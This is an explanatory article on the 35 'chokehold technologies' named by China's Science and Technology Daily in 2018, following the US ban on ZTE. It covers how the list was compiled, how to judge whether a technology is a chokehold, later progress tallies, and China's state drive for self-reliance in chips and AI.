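# China's 35 "chokehold technologies" (2018) and the drive for self-reliance in chips and AI

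## The 2018 newspaper series and the 35 technologies it named

A chokehold technology (卡脖子技术, literally "neck-choking technology") is one that China must import and that a few foreign suppliers could withhold. The best-known list comes from *Science and Technology Daily* (科技日报), a state newspaper in Beijing, which published an article on each of 35 technologies between 19 April and 3 July 2018. The technologies include the machines that print computer chips, the steel in aircraft landing gear and the cutters that regrind railway track. *Decoding China's Technology and Industrial Policy* (2024) describes the list as the most complete and concrete one published. The first article appeared four days after the United States barred the Chinese telecoms firm ZTE from buying American parts, and the second was about ZTE's chips.

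### The order against ZTE

ZTE, based in Shenzhen, makes equipment for telephone networks and, in 2018, also sold large numbers of cheap smartphones abroad. Its trouble with the American government began over its business in Iran. American export controls forbid the sale of certain goods, software or know-how abroad, or require a licence for it, and they also apply when a foreign company resells American equipment. In March 2017 ZTE admitted 380 violations. It had built networks in Iran with American equipment, shipped equipment to North Korea, and destroyed evidence while under investigation. It accepted civil and criminal penalties of $1.19 billion. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, also imposed a seven-year ban on all ZTE's dealings in American goods, but suspended it on condition that the company commit no further violations and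 answer questions truthfully.

ZTE broke the second condition. According to the Federal Register's *Order Activating Suspended Denial Order Relating to Zhongxing Telecommunications Equipment Corporation* (2018), the company had written to the US government in November 2016 and July 2017, saying that it had disciplined, or soon would discipline, 39 employees involved in the Iran business. When BIS asked for the paperwork in February 2018, it learned that ZTE had never sent the letters of reprimand and had paid all but one of the employees their 2016 bonus. On 15 April BIS activated the ban in full, to run until 13 March 2025.

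The legal ground was therefore a breach of probation and had nothing to do with Chinese chipmaking. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Secretary Ross Announces Activation of ZTE Denial Order* (2018) describes the ban as "unrelated to any ongoing trade-related actions". But Zhang and Mcmorrow (2018) reported that Chinese officials objected to it during trade talks in Beijing a few weeks later.

The order barred anyone, American or foreign, from exporting or re-exporting to ZTE any item subject to the US regulations, and from servicing such an item if ZTE owned it. According to *Commerce Suspends Export Privileges of Chinese Telecom Giant ZTE* (2018), a law firm's alert to its clients, the ban covered even common off-the-shelf electronic parts and commercial software. American companies supplied an estimated 25 to 30 percent of the components in ZTE's products, according to JD Supra, a legal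 news site, including some that the products could not work without. ZTE's phones ran on American chips and Google's Android operating system, and its fibre-optic networks also needed American parts.

In March 2018, ZTE had already told BIS that a ban "would effectively destroy the Company." It argued that it could not have lied on purpose, because it would not have risked a ban to avoid cutting some bonuses and sending some letters. The official who signed the order called ZTE's reasons red herrings. On 9 May, ZTE told the Hong Kong stock exchange in its *Inside Information Announcement* (2018) that its "major operating activities" had ceased.

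Political intervention and a large payment saved ZTE. In May, President Trump announced that he had told the Commerce Department to help get the company "back into business", according to International Trade Insights' *Commerce Strikes Deal with Chinese Telecom Company ZTE* (2018). A new settlement followed on 8 June and set the civil penalty at $1.761 billion. ZTE had already paid $361 million in 2017; it now paid another $1 billion and put the remaining $400 million in escrow, according to the Federal Register's *Order Terminating Denial Order Issued on April 15, 2018* (2018). BIS lifted the ban on 13 July. ZTE also had to replace its whole board and senior leadership and accept, for ten years, a compliance team chosen by BIS, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Lifts Ban After ZTE Deposits Final Tranche* (2018). The settlement included a new ten-year ban,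 suspended as the first had initially been. The newspaper series began and ended while the original ban was formally in force.

### Chips, and how many of them China bought

A chip, or integrated circuit, is a small piece of silicon with a circuit of microscopic switches called transistors, billions of them in an advanced processor. In 2017 China imported $260.1 billion worth of chips, more than it spent on imported oil, and exported $66.9 billion worth. Wang and Li (2018) reported these customs figures in *China Youth Daily* nine days after the order. Some of the imported chips left China again inside phones and computers, so the import figure reflects the country's assembly trade as well as its own demand.

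On the evening of 18 April, Chinese computer scientists called an emergency meeting at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Computing Technology, where researchers had developed the domestic Loongson processor. The organisers showed a chart of China's share of the chips in servers, personal computers, phones, televisions and other products. The share was zero in more than half of the categories, and the highest was 22 percent, for processors in mobile devices. The organisers asked whether the chart could be right.

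Lithography machines, which print a chip's circuits, recur throughout the debate. They shine light through a patterned plate onto a silicon disc coated with a light-sensitive material called photoresist. The factory then etches the pattern into the silicon and repeats the process layer by layer. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Finer printing fits more transistors onto the same area, and the industry names its generations in nanometres (millionths of a millimetre). In 2018 the most advanced foreign factories mass-produced chips at 10 nanometres, while the most advanced Chinese factories were two generations behind at 28. Chinese-made lithography machines had reached only 90 nanometres.

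Before a factory can make a chip, engineers design its circuit with electronic design automation (EDA) software, which lays out the transistors and wiring and checks that the result will work. Three companies, Cadence, Synopsys and Mentor, took 70 percent of the world's EDA revenue. Chinese programs could handle some smaller or specialised circuits, but not large digital ones.

### The newspaper and its articles

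The Ministry of Science and Technology supervises *Science and Technology Daily*, a weekday newspaper, which gave the series some official weight. But the series was journalism based on interviews, and it set no targets or budgets. It was also unusually frank. In policy documents, Chinese officials often complain that others control the country's "key and core technologies" (关键核心技术), the official term for a wider class of strategic technologies. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, observes in its study of the series that these documents rarely specify which technologies are meant or who controls them.

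CSET also compiled *Key Details of the 35 "Chokepoint" Technologies*, an appendix that summarizes each article. Every article started on the front page, often under a headline about illness or embarrassment ("The Intractable 'Rust Disease' of Rocket Engines"). A typical article named the foreign suppliers, quoted Chinese engineers or professors on how far behind China was, and ended with China's efforts to catch up.

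The 7 June article, on tunnel boring machines, illustrates the pattern. China built about 450 of these machines a year, and an engineer at one manufacturer rated them close to the world's best. But China imported the main bearings, which are almost impossible to repair once a machine is underground, at a cost of nearly $150 million a year. Only four companies made such bearings, led by Germany's Rothe Erde. A Chinese institute had mastered bearings three metres across and hoped to test its bearings in complete machines that year, while Rothe Erde had made bearings more than seven metres across.

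Other articles fit the pattern less well. The ones on operating systems and transmission electron microscopes mentioned no catch-up effort. The article on rocket steel named no foreign supplier or country; CSET guesses that the newspaper did not want to reveal whose steel China was copying. Seven of the 35 articles quoted only one expert. In the lithography article, that expert was the general manager of Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, China's own maker of the machines. In the article on microspheres, tiny beads that hold the layers of a screen apart, it was the chairman of a company that makes them. Their technical detail may well be sound, but people who sell the domestic alternative have reasons to stress both the danger of imports and their own progress.

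### The 35 technologies

The numbers in the table give the order of publication, and the suppliers are the main ones in CSET's appendix.

| Field | Technology | Leading foreign suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and electronics | Lithography machines (1) | ASML (Netherlands); Nikon, Canon (Japan) |
| | Microchips (2) | Intel (US); Arm (UK) |
| | Vacuum evaporators for OLED screens (6) | Canon Tokki (Japan) |
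| | Radio-frequency components for phones (7) | Skyworks, Qorvo, Broadcom (US) |
| | High-end capacitors and resistors (12) | Murata, TDK, Kyocera (Japan) |
| | Photoresists (21) | TOK, JSR, Sumitomo Chemical, Shin-Etsu (Japan) |
| Software | Operating systems (3) | Google, Apple, Microsoft (US) |
| | EDA and other core industrial software (13) | Cadence, Synopsys (US); Mentor (now Siemens, Germany) |
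| | Core algorithms for robots (15) | FANUC, Yaskawa (Japan); ABB (Switzerland/Sweden); KUKA (Germany) |
| | Aviation design software (20) | Dassault (France); Ansys and others (US) |
| | Database management systems (34) | Oracle, IBM, Microsoft, Teradata (US) |
| Aerospace | Engine nacelles, the housings of jet engines (4) | Goodrich (US); Nexcelle (US/France) |
| | Airworthiness standards (11) | Regulators: FAA (US), EASA (Europe) |
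| | Landing-gear steel (16) | US, Japan, Europe; no firm singled out |
| | Epoxy for high-end carbon fibre (32) | Toray (Japan); Huntsman (US) |
| | Stainless steel for rocket engines (33) | None named |
| Materials | Indium tin oxide targets, for coating screens (14) | Mitsui, Tosoh, Hitachi and others (Japan); Corning (US) |
| | High-end bearing steel (18) | TimkenSteel (US); SKF (Sweden) |
| | Microspheres (25) | Sekisui (Japan) |
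| Machinery | Touch sensors for robots (5) | ATI (US); Japanese makers |
| | Milling cutters for rail maintenance (17) | Boehlerit (Austria); German makers |
| | High-pressure piston pumps (19) | Unnamed firms in the US, Germany and Japan |
| | Main bearings for tunnel boring machines (24) | Rothe Erde (Germany) |
| | Underwater connectors (26) | Teledyne ODI (US); German makers |
| | Power sources for underwater welding (28) | Unnamed European firms |
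| | Ultra-precision polishing (31) | Unnamed firms in the US and Japan |
| Instruments and medicine | Reagents for iCLIP, a method of finding where proteins bind to RNA (8) | Illumina (US) |
| | Transmission electron microscopes (23) | JEOL, Hitachi (Japan); FEI (US) |
| | Components for medical scanners (30) | Philips (Netherlands); Siemens (Germany); GE (US) |
| | Scanning electron microscopes (35) | US, Japan, Germany, Czechia; no firm singled out |
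| Vehicles and energy | Heavy-duty gas turbines (9) | GE (US); Mitsubishi (Japan); Siemens (Germany); Ansaldo (Italy) |
| | LiDAR, laser sensors for self-driving cars (10) | Velodyne (US) |
| | Common-rail injection for diesel engines (22) | Bosch, Continental (Germany); DENSO (Japan); Delphi (now US-owned) |
| | Key materials for fuel cells (27) | Toyota (Japan) |
| | Lithium battery separators (29) | Asahi Kasei, Tonen (Japan); 3M (US) |

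A chip embargo prompted the series, but only seven of the 35 technologies belong even partly to the chip industry. CSET files the articles on lithography machines, chips and EDA software under microchips only. The other four technologies that belong at least partly to the industry are radio-frequency components, photoresists, microspheres and precision polishing. Most of the remaining articles cover older heavy and precision industry, such as pumps, bearings, steel and turbines.

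The list does not include artificial intelligence in today's sense. The one title that suggests it, "core algorithms", refers to the programs that coordinate an industrial robot arm's motors, usually six or more, so that the arm moves precisely and seldom fails. The next closest item is LiDAR, which is a sensor. The series names Intel and Arm as chip suppliers, but not Nvidia, whose processors train AI models.

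Japan or a Japanese company appears as a leading supplier in 18 of the 35 entries. In seven of those 18, including lithography, CSET lists no American supplier.

### Liu Yadong's speech

On 21 June 2018, the day the newspaper printed its article on battery separators, its editor-in-chief Liu Yadong criticized the Chinese press in a speech in Beijing titled "Where Are Our Bottlenecks?" State media had been celebrating high-speed rail, mobile payment, bike-sharing and online shopping as China's "New Four Great Inventions", after the original four of paper, printing, gunpowder and the compass, and some commentators held that China had already overtaken the United States. Liu said the large gap with the West ought to be common knowledge. Leng's *China must stop fooling itself it is a world leader* quotes him as saying that the gap became a problem when the people hyping China's achievements "fooled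 the leadership, the public and even themselves". He also thought the boasting was dangerous because it fed foreign talk of a "China threat", according to The China Project's *China should stop exaggerating its technological advancements, says state-owned newspaper editor*.

In a second speech that August, he argued that behind the shortage of machines and materials, China most lacked "scientific spirit", meaning a pursuit of truth and a tolerance of failure that the general public would share with scientists. He blamed its absence for weak basic research and academic fraud. The South China Morning Post's *A century on, China still lacks the drive for scientific truth* (2018) reported him as saying that China had lacked this spirit in 1919, when students of the May Fourth Movement called for science and democracy, and would still lack it in 2019.

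At first, the editor won praise for accusing state media of fooling the country's leaders. Chinese outlets called his June speech a shock "from inside the system", and the nationalist *Global Times* treated it as part of a self-examination that the trade war and the ZTE penalties had made necessary, according to China Media Project's *This Week in China's Media*. Hu Xijin, the editor of *Global Times*, wrote under a pseudonym that such voices helped Chinese society "keep a clear head". *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's main newspaper, ran similar commentaries online. The criticism was timely because Beijing was reportedly telling the press to play down Made in China 2025, its plan for industrial modernisation, which Trump had singled out for attack.

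By August the tone had shifted. A signed commentary in *People's Daily* rejected the idea that Chinese overconfidence had provoked the trade war, arguing that an elephant cannot hide behind a small tree. It is harder to know how ordinary readers took the speech. The China Project wrote that it had "provoked reflection among the Chinese public", and that the ZTE ban had already dampened optimism about Chinese technology, but these are reporters' impressions, not survey results.

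### The summary of 2020

On 24 September 2020, a website that CSET identifies as the Ministry of Education's published a summary of all 35 articles. Two days earlier, *Ministry of Education draws talent cultivation plan to break foreign tech 'strangleholds'* (Zhao, 2020) had reported on the ministry's new programme to train people in key technologies, which may explain the renewed interest in the series. CSET translated the summary into English as *35 Key "Stranglehold" Technologies* (2021).

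The summary cuts each article to a paragraph or so. It drops the named experts and most of what they said about catching up, which makes the picture much bleaker than in the 2018 originals. The original article on LiDAR quoted a Chinese manufacturer whose sensor sold for about the same price as Velodyne's, and a researcher who thought China could start level with foreign firms in the next generation of the technology. The summary omits both and describes Chinese products as having "almost no influence". It also leaves out Hu Weiwu, the head of the Loongson project, who predicted in the original article on chips that China could have coped with an embargo like ZTE's had it come in 2023.

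Its replacement was not always accurate. The summary puts the domestic share of chips at zero in "many fields", including communication devices. The chart at the April 2018 meeting used the same five headings, from computer systems to display and video, but put Chinese companies' share of processors in mobile devices at 22 percent.

The editors also did not update the numbers. Readers in late 2020 still found Android's market share for 2017 and a two-generation lag in chips measured against the best factories of 2018.

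## What counts as a chokehold technology, and when one has been removed

Not every import is a chokehold. A foreign government can do China serious harm by cutting off a product only if four conditions hold at once:

- Chinese industry needs the product.
- A few foreign companies supply most of it.
- A government with power over those companies could stop the sales.
- No substitute is ready, either from China or from a country that would keep selling.

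These conditions are implicit in most of the 35 articles, but Chinese writers often use the term more loosely. Lu Xicheng (2023), a computer scientist and member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, defines chokehold technologies as those missing from an industry's supply and innovation chain, usually difficult ones that China cannot soon develop alone. This definition doesn't require a foreign supplier, so almost any hard engineering problem would qualify.

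A loose definition of a chokehold technology produces a long list. Yang, Wu and colleagues, in *Research on Identifying "Bottleneck" Key Technologies Based on Patent Mining*, scored technologies on 12 indicators and found 305 chokeholds in analytical instruments alone, almost nine times the 35 that the newspaper had named for the whole economy. But patents show who owns an invention, and give little evidence of whether a buyer could find another supplier. A 2024 review of such work, *Research Progress on Connotation Characteristics and Identification Methods of Strangle Technology in China*, found that the methods were immature and that scholars had studied technical gaps closely but had not studied international relations enough.

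The official term, "key and core technologies", covers much more than chokehold technologies. According to *Decoding China's Technology and Industrial Policy*, it includes "short boards", where China is weak and depends on imports, and "long boards", such as electric vehicles and solar panels, where China is strong. It also includes fields that China hopes to lead, such as quantum computing. In a 2006 plan, "core technologies" meant a few technologies that China had not mastered and could not buy abroad. A chokehold technology in the 2018 sense is usually one that China can buy now but might lose access to.

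*Strengthening Industrial Foundation of China* (Chen, Gan and colleagues, 2026) reserves "chokehold" for parts, materials, processes and software outside China's control, and uses "short board" for products that are not reliable or consistent enough. Officials seldom keep to this distinction. In 2022, for example, the industry department of Shaanxi province published a list of 100 projects with "chokehold", "short board" and "key and core technologies" in its title.

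The distinction matters because an embargo does less damage when a domestic substitute exists, even if it is worse. In 2018 Chinese high-pressure pumps ran for under 2,000 hours on average before failing, while foreign ones ran for over 8,000. A factory that lost its foreign pumps would have more breakdowns, but it could still use Chinese ones.

### Four entries under the test

Lithography machines meet all four conditions. Chip factories cannot work without them, and three companies in the Netherlands and Japan led the market. The best Chinese machine had reached 90 nanometres, the level of a processor sold in 2004, while foreign machines had reached a dozen or so. A lithography machine has two moving tables, one for the patterned plate and one for the surface to be printed. They must stay in step to within two nanometres while accelerating like a missile at launch, according to the summary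 that CSET translated. ASML, the Dutch market leader, buys its lenses from the German company Zeiss, which needed decades to learn to make them. He Rongming, the head of China's lithography company, recalled an ASML engineer telling him that his company could not build the machine even with the blueprints.

EDA software also fits the definition, though less closely. Two of the three firms that dominated the market were American. Chinese programs worked on the same principles but did not support the newest manufacturing processes. Software is easier to copy than a machine, and the engineer the newspaper interviewed expected users to turn to pirated versions during a short ban.

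The newspaper's headline on photoresists was about the chip industry, but the article's main evidence came from display screens. China imported almost all the photoresist for its liquid-crystal displays, mostly from four Japanese companies. BOE, a Chinese screen maker with 17 production sites, still used foreign photoresist in its high-end panels. A Chinese supplier that found the right formula would still have had to import ingredients such as colour pastes from Japan.

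The entry on robot control algorithms is the weakest of the four. Four foreign companies led the field, but one of them, KUKA, belongs to the Chinese appliance maker Midea. China also made its own industrial robots, but they failed several times as often as foreign ones, and some Chinese robotics companies preferred to buy second-hand imports and pay a "restart fee". Most factories therefore had a "short board", or weak point. The newspaper thought that China had to import robots only for aerospace, military and other high-precision work.

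### Why the dependence lasted

Much of what China lacked was tacit knowledge, which people gain by practice and which blueprints and patents do not convey. Engineers knew which metals went into the cutters for railway track, but not the proportions or how to combine them. Chinese steelmakers had experimented with adding rare earths to steel since the 1980s, and the result "sometimes became good, sometimes bad". Researchers who wanted to start an electron microscope company looked for a shortcut in the patents of FEI, an American maker, but learned that many of its processes were closer to secret recipes that the company had never published.

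Buyers also had good reasons to avoid Chinese products. A pair of connectors that engineers can plug together on the seabed cost between $30,000 and $120,000, but a failure could cost an oil company far more. One oil company told a Chinese manufacturer that oil companies "wouldn't dare to use" domestic connectors. Banks and telecoms companies avoided Chinese database software because they could not risk a breakdown. This left Chinese makers with few users to show them what to improve. Lu describes the same problem in 2023, with equipment makers avoiding domestic parts whenever they can, so that suppliers never get the chance to move up.

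Foreign price cuts made catching up less profitable. The newspaper wrote that in robotics, foreign companies tried to push down component prices after a Chinese breakthrough, which left Chinese firms unwilling to pay for research. Prices for indium tin oxide targets, a material for making screens, fell 90 percent from their peak, and more than 20 Chinese producers suffered heavy losses. The newspaper blamed foreign monopolies for this too, but prices may also have collapsed because too many producers entered the market. *Key Details of the 35 "Chokepoint" Technologies* does not include enough information to tell which happened.

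Other Chinese inventions never got beyond the laboratory. One prototype of an underwater connector was damaged in trials and never mass-produced. Chinese institutes began writing aircraft design software in the 1980s, around the same time as foreign companies, but only the institute that had written a program could understand it, and nobody bothered to improve the interface. Yao Weixing, an aircraft designer, wanted universities to change their annual evaluations so that researchers could spend several years on one program without being marked down. Moving inventions out of the laboratory is still a problem. In 2025 the government chose 67 technologies as its top priorities for commercialisation and assigned each to a company, institute or university, according to CSET.

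### Hard cases

Indium tin oxide (ITO) forms the transparent, electrically conducting film in a flat screen. Manufacturers make the film by knocking material off a slab of ITO, called a target. China mined the best indium and tin and exported them to Japan, but imported about half of the more than 1,000 tons of targets it used each year. It lacked the furnaces to make large targets, so its own were less than 800 millimetres wide, while foreign ones reached 1,200. China clearly depended on imports, but the case for a chokehold is weaker, because CSET's appendix lists seven leading suppliers in three countries and China could have answered an embargo by withholding the metal.

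The entry on airworthiness standards describes a barrier to exports more than a threat to supply. China's safety rules for aircraft engines, issued in 2009, were close to the American ones, but China had designed so few engines that it had little experience of applying the rules. American and European regulators did not recognise its certificates, which kept Chinese engines out of foreign airspace. Chinese laboratories cannot develop a substitute for that recognition, as they might for an imported product.

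The iCLIP method for studying RNA is unpatented and described in scientific journals, but using it requires different antibodies for each type of cell, which take three to six months to produce. When the journals *Nature* and *Cell* asked one Chinese laboratory for iCLIP results, it had to buy materials from abroad. If there was a chokehold here, it was in the supplies and laboratory experience, not the method.

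Android is free for Chinese phone makers, but it fits the definition better than the other three. It had 85.9 percent of the market in 2017, and Apple had nearly all the rest. The newspaper warned that Google could cut Chinese companies off at any time. Writing a rival system would not have been enough. Samsung introduced its own, Tizen, in 2013 but was still selling Android phones five years later.

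### What it takes to remove a chokehold

An announcement that China has solved a chokehold may mean that a prototype works, that a factory is mass-producing it, that customers are buying it, or that the whole supply chain is domestic. One of these can be true without the others, as happened with the ballpoint pen. China made pens in huge numbers but imported the tiny steel tips. In 2011 the science ministry started a research project on pen materials. After five years and 60 million yuan of state money, the steelmaker TISCO announced success, and its shares rose by nearly 30 percent. Yet years later China reportedly still imported 80 percent of its tips. The domestic tips worked poorly with the pen makers' Swiss machines and their Japanese and German ink, and the quantities needed were too small to justify a steel mill's production line.

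Lin Xueping, a Chinese expert on industry, calls chokehold products "just the tip of the iceberg" in his book *Supply Chain Attack and Defense*. He thinks listing them is far from enough, because each depends on many other suppliers. One of the 35 articles describes an example, a Suzhou company that broke a Japanese monopoly by inventing its own way of growing microspheres of uniform size. The company had to import raw materials because Chinese ones were too impure, and Chinese reaction vessels left too much iron in the product.

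Hardly any country could claim to have removed a chokehold, however, if that required a wholly domestic supply chain. Weeks after the ZTE ban, Li Guojie, a senior computer scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, proposed a more modest goal in *Lessons of the "ZTE Incident" for Scientific and Technological Work* (2018). He wrote that China could not replace all its imported chips and did not need to, and that it should sort them by urgency and focus on the critical ones. He also thought that Chinese chip and software makers needed customers willing to try their products more than they needed research grants, and that government offices and state-owned companies had a duty to be those customers.

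A country can escape a chokehold without beating its foreign rivals, because self-sufficiency is enough to withstand an embargo. Rhodium Group's *Was Made in China 2025 Successful?* (2025) measures dependence on imports separately from global competitiveness. It found that Chinese makers of car antennas, for example, had achieved significant self-sufficiency without becoming competitive abroad.

### LiDAR, then and now

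LiDAR is one of the clearer successes. In 2018 Velodyne had over 80 percent of the market, and almost every self-driving car with LiDAR used its sensors. A Chinese company was already selling a sensor at a similar price, so China lacked customers more than a product. According to Amber Zhang's *China's self-sufficiency in 35 critical "stranglehold" technologies* (2025), two Chinese companies, Hesai and RoboSense, were competitive worldwide by 2025. An American ban on finished sensors would no longer leave Chinese carmakers without a supplier. Zhang does not address whether the Chinese sensors depend on foreign lasers or chips.

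### Who counted 21 of the 35

An often-repeated tally that China has solved at least 21 of the 35 appears in DiskMFR's *China's 35 Critical Technologies*, an unsigned and undated post on a vendor's blog, apparently from 2023. The post gives the latest public news found on each technology, and some of it is weak evidence. For LiDAR, it cites a single company's announcement. For engine nacelles, it reports that a housing for a foreign engine had reached the port of Tianjin for assembly in China. For airworthiness standards, the latest development it lists is the opening of a certification centre in October 2017, six months before the series began.

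The figure of 60 to 70 percent comes from Zhang's newsletter. Her introduction states that China "has broken foreign monopolies" in that share of the technologies, but the Chinese article she translates claims only "meaningful breakthroughs or partial progress", which could describe almost any active research programme. The same article mentions domestic substitution in "over 21 areas". Since 21 is 60 percent of 35, the newer figure may repeat the older tally.

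The article's categories are also hard to follow. It lists lithography under partial progress but also lists EUV lithography under foreign domination, and it rates aircraft engines, although the newspaper had listed only engine housings. If the 21 areas don't include the five successes it describes individually, its categories add up to more than 35.

### The Academy's assessment of 2026

The Chinese Academy of Engineering took more care, but it addressed a different question, which was how far 16 industries had met the goals of Made in China 2025. According to *Evaluation of Breakthrough Development Effectiveness in Ten Key Areas of China's Manufacturing Industry* (Wang, You and colleagues, 2026), 26 academy members and more than 500 specialists graded each industry on its global market share, technology and supply chain security as of the end of 2024.

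Five industries exceeded their goals: telecoms equipment, ships, railways, electric vehicles and power equipment. Two met them, and eight "basically" met them, including chips, robots, aircraft and new materials. Operating systems and industrial software missed their goal. Chinese operating systems existed, but foreign ones still dominated on computers and phones. Chinese companies could replace foreign programs for two-dimensional design, but not the high-end ones for three-dimensional design and simulation. Banks, telecoms companies and energy firms had only just begun to use Chinese databases.

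An industry can "basically" meet its goals and still contain a chokehold. Chips received that grade, but Wang and colleagues also list them among six chokehold industries that need another five to ten years of concentrated work. The other five are machine tools, high-end instruments, aircraft engines, basic software and advanced materials. Robots have advanced further. In 2024 Chinese brands took almost 60 percent of the Chinese market and outsold foreign brands for the first time, though high-performance components remained a weakness.

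The assessment also casts doubt on the optimistic tallies. Zhang's article puts heavy-duty gas turbines first among the technologies with "full or near-complete substitution". A Chinese 50-megawatt turbine, just large enough to count as heavy-duty, ran at full load in 2020, but Wang and colleagues report that the 300-megawatt model was still undergoing tests.

The Academy was not a neutral judge, since its own consulting centre had helped write the technology roadmaps used to measure progress. *Made in China 2025* (2025), from the USCC, an American government commission, broadly agreed with the Academy, concluding that China had met or exceeded many of the plan's targets. But by Wang and colleagues' own account, the commission found that China had missed its core goals in high-end machine tools, farm machinery, new materials and commercial aircraft, all of which the Academy placed in industries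 that had "basically" met their goals.

A companion study by Chen and colleagues comes closer to counting individual technologies. They report that China has completed more than half of the products and technologies in a 2021 catalogue of basic parts, materials, processes and software. They count ITO targets among the successes; Chinese competition has forced the price of Japanese targets down by 80 percent. They expect China to have "basically" solved the chokeholds in these industrial foundations by 2030.

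## The whole-nation drive for self-reliance in chips and AI

The whole-nation system (新型举国体制) is China's policy of directing state bodies, laboratories, companies and money together toward chosen technologies. The Communist Party's Central Committee adopted it in 2019. The idea goes back to the 1960s, when China built nuclear weapons and ballistic missiles without Soviet help, and Chinese officials also use the phrase for the national Olympic team. The old system served a few top-priority projects under strict central planning. *Decoding China's Technology and Industrial Policy* describes the new one as broader and looser, with companies competing under government guidance and earning rewards for hitting targets.

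### How the system works

Ministries and state academies choose the targets, often from lists they don't publish. A ministry can then announce a technical task and a deadline and invite teams to apply. The teams, called innovation consortia, combine companies, universities and research institutes. The first national one, led by the phone maker Xiaomi, had more than 40 partners and worked on automated manufacturing. According to Schindowski, Groenewegen-Lau and Zenglein (2026), in *Industrial Policy and Technology Linkages*, the winning team gets subsidies and access to state laboratories, and if it succeeds it also gets patent rights and help bringing the product to market. Because a single winner may fail, the ministry sometimes has several teams work on the same task and picks one or two at the end, a method known as "horse racing".

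Money comes through research programmes, state investment funds and the stock market. The industry ministry certifies promising small suppliers as "little giants" and encourages them to sell shares to the public. According to Schindowski and colleagues, little giants made up about 58 percent of new listings on China's main boards in 2024.

Finding buyers is harder, since Chinese companies had good reasons to prefer proven imports. One answer is long-term supply agreements. Another is to appoint a "chain leader", an official or state-owned company that works with the dominant company in an industry to strengthen its weak suppliers. In lithography, Huawei, the telecoms and chip company, has taken on much of this work. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026), which summarises a Financial Times investigation, reports that Huawei invests in equipment makers and helps get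 their machines into Chinese chip factories. Lin Qingyuan, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, told the newspaper that a prototype achieves nothing by itself and that thousands of vendors and customers have to act together.

It is unclear how far the system concentrates resources. Qian (2025) found poor coordination between government, universities and industry. Groenewegen-Lau (2024), in *Whole-of-Nation Innovation*, found no public evidence that Beijing had a shortlist of top priorities. Other researchers had pieced together about 50 favoured technologies, which he considered too many. But the lack of a public shortlist is weak evidence that none exists, because at least one large project was secret. According to StratNews Global's *China's 'Manhattan Project' Targets Semiconductors*, Reuters revealed in December 2025 that China had spent six years trying to build its own EUV machine,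 with thousands of engineers and Huawei as coordinator.

### From speeches to institutions

President Xi Jinping told a conference on cybersecurity on 20 April 2018 that core technologies were "important instruments of the state". The speech came five days after the order against ZTE and one day after the newspaper's first article. All seven members of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's top body, attended. Xi had often mentioned core technologies at the same conference in 2016, but DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Puts 'Indigenous Innovation' and 'Core Technologies' at the Center* judged that the new speech put more weight on developing them at home. He then toured chip and fibre-optic companies in Wuhan and called for self-reliance.

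In a second speech, on 28 May, Xi listed China's bottlenecks as machine tools, high-end chips, basic software and hardware, development platforms, algorithms, components and materials. He warned that China could not count on buying core technologies, but also that it could not innovate "with closed doors". The Party journal *Qiushi* did not publish the speech until March 2021, and DigiChina translated it as *Strive to Become the World's Primary Center for Science* (2021). In 2018, readers could therefore learn much more about the problem from *Science and Technology Daily* than from Xi.

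In April 2019 the government's National Natural Science Foundation, which funds much of China's basic research, invited academics to submit proposals for a one-year study of how to solve the "chokepoint" problem. Huawei's chief financial officer had been arrested in Canada four months earlier, and Chinese leaders feared that the company would lose its American suppliers. *Chokepoint Consortium* (Laha, 2023), which traces what came of the study, reports that six lead scholars managed dozens of researchers on small budgets of 250,000 yuan ($35,000) for the general project and 160,000 yuan ($22,000) for the narrower topics.

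Chen Jin, an innovation scholar at Tsinghua University, led the general project. He and a co-author argued that China's way of organising research could not solve the problem because ministries coordinated too poorly. They wanted a higher-level body to make decisions and a system to warn of threats early. Zhang Zhihe of Shaanxi Normal University studied the chip industry with the memory maker YMTC and other companies in Hubei province. He recommended training more people, funding basic science and getting universities to work with companies. He noted that foreign chipmakers paid for research out of their profits, which YMTC could not yet do.

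According to a summary on Zhang's university website, eight senior officials assessed the project's reports, and a confidential report went to Vice Premier Liu He. Laha doubts that the research changed much, because officials were probably already considering many of the same ideas. For example, the government had begun to refocus its engineering research centres on chokeholds before Zhang's paper on the subject came out.

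By September 2020 officials were speaking more bluntly. On 11 September Xi told scientists that others controlled some key and core technologies and that China relied on imports for some key parts and materials. Five days later Bai Chunli, the president of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, promised to turn Washington's list of controlled technologies into research tasks. He called the list "our mission for scientific and technological development", according to the South China Morning Post's *US technology embargo list gives China a blueprint for home-grown innovation*. The Academy gave itself ten years to close the gaps. Lu Zhenhua's *China's National Science Academy Vows to Close Tech Gaps in 10 Years* (2020) reports that its priorities included aircraft tyres, bearing steel and lithography machines, and that some of its teams had taken a "warrior's oath".

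In March 2023 the Party created the Central Science and Technology Commission, which ranks above the ministries and resembles the body that oversaw the nuclear weapons programme under Mao. Ding Xuexiang, a vice premier and confidant of Xi, chairs it. The Ministry of Science and Technology became its supporting agency. Chen Jin had recommended something similar three years earlier.

The 2026–2030 five-year plan continues in the same direction. In October 2025, the Central Committee outlined the plan and called for faster progress towards self-reliance in science and technology. Schindowski and colleagues note that the committee also made pursuing development and security together a guiding principle, so officials should consider whether a supply chain could survive a foreign cutoff as well as whether it is cheap.

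### The chip funds

The National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, usually called the Big Fund, buys shares in Chinese chip companies. Its first round, which began in 2014, went mostly to chip design and manufacturing. *China's Counter-Strategy to American Export Controls in Integrated Circuits* (Fuller, 2021) reports that only 4.2 percent went to equipment and materials, shared among 14 companies.

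The fund's second round, in July 2019, put far more into the weakest parts of the supply chain. It invested 20 times as much in the EDA company Giga-da as the first round had in Huada Empyrean, another EDA company. In 2020 the government added tax breaks for makers of chip equipment. A third round followed in May 2024 with 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion), slightly more than the first two combined.

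The money did not always go where Beijing intended. In 2022 the fund was at the centre of a series of corruption investigations.

### Did the newspaper series shape the drive?

The case for the list's influence is based mainly on similar wording. The series applied the chokehold idea to 35 specific products, and a year later the science foundation used the same word in the title of its study. Bai spoke of avoiding "being strangled", and eight days after his press conference the Ministry of Education's website published a summary of the list. Groenewegen-Lau calls the list the best available proxy for an official list of key and core technologies, although he misdates it to 2016. His assessment shows that the list is useful to outsiders, but not that Chinese planners used it.

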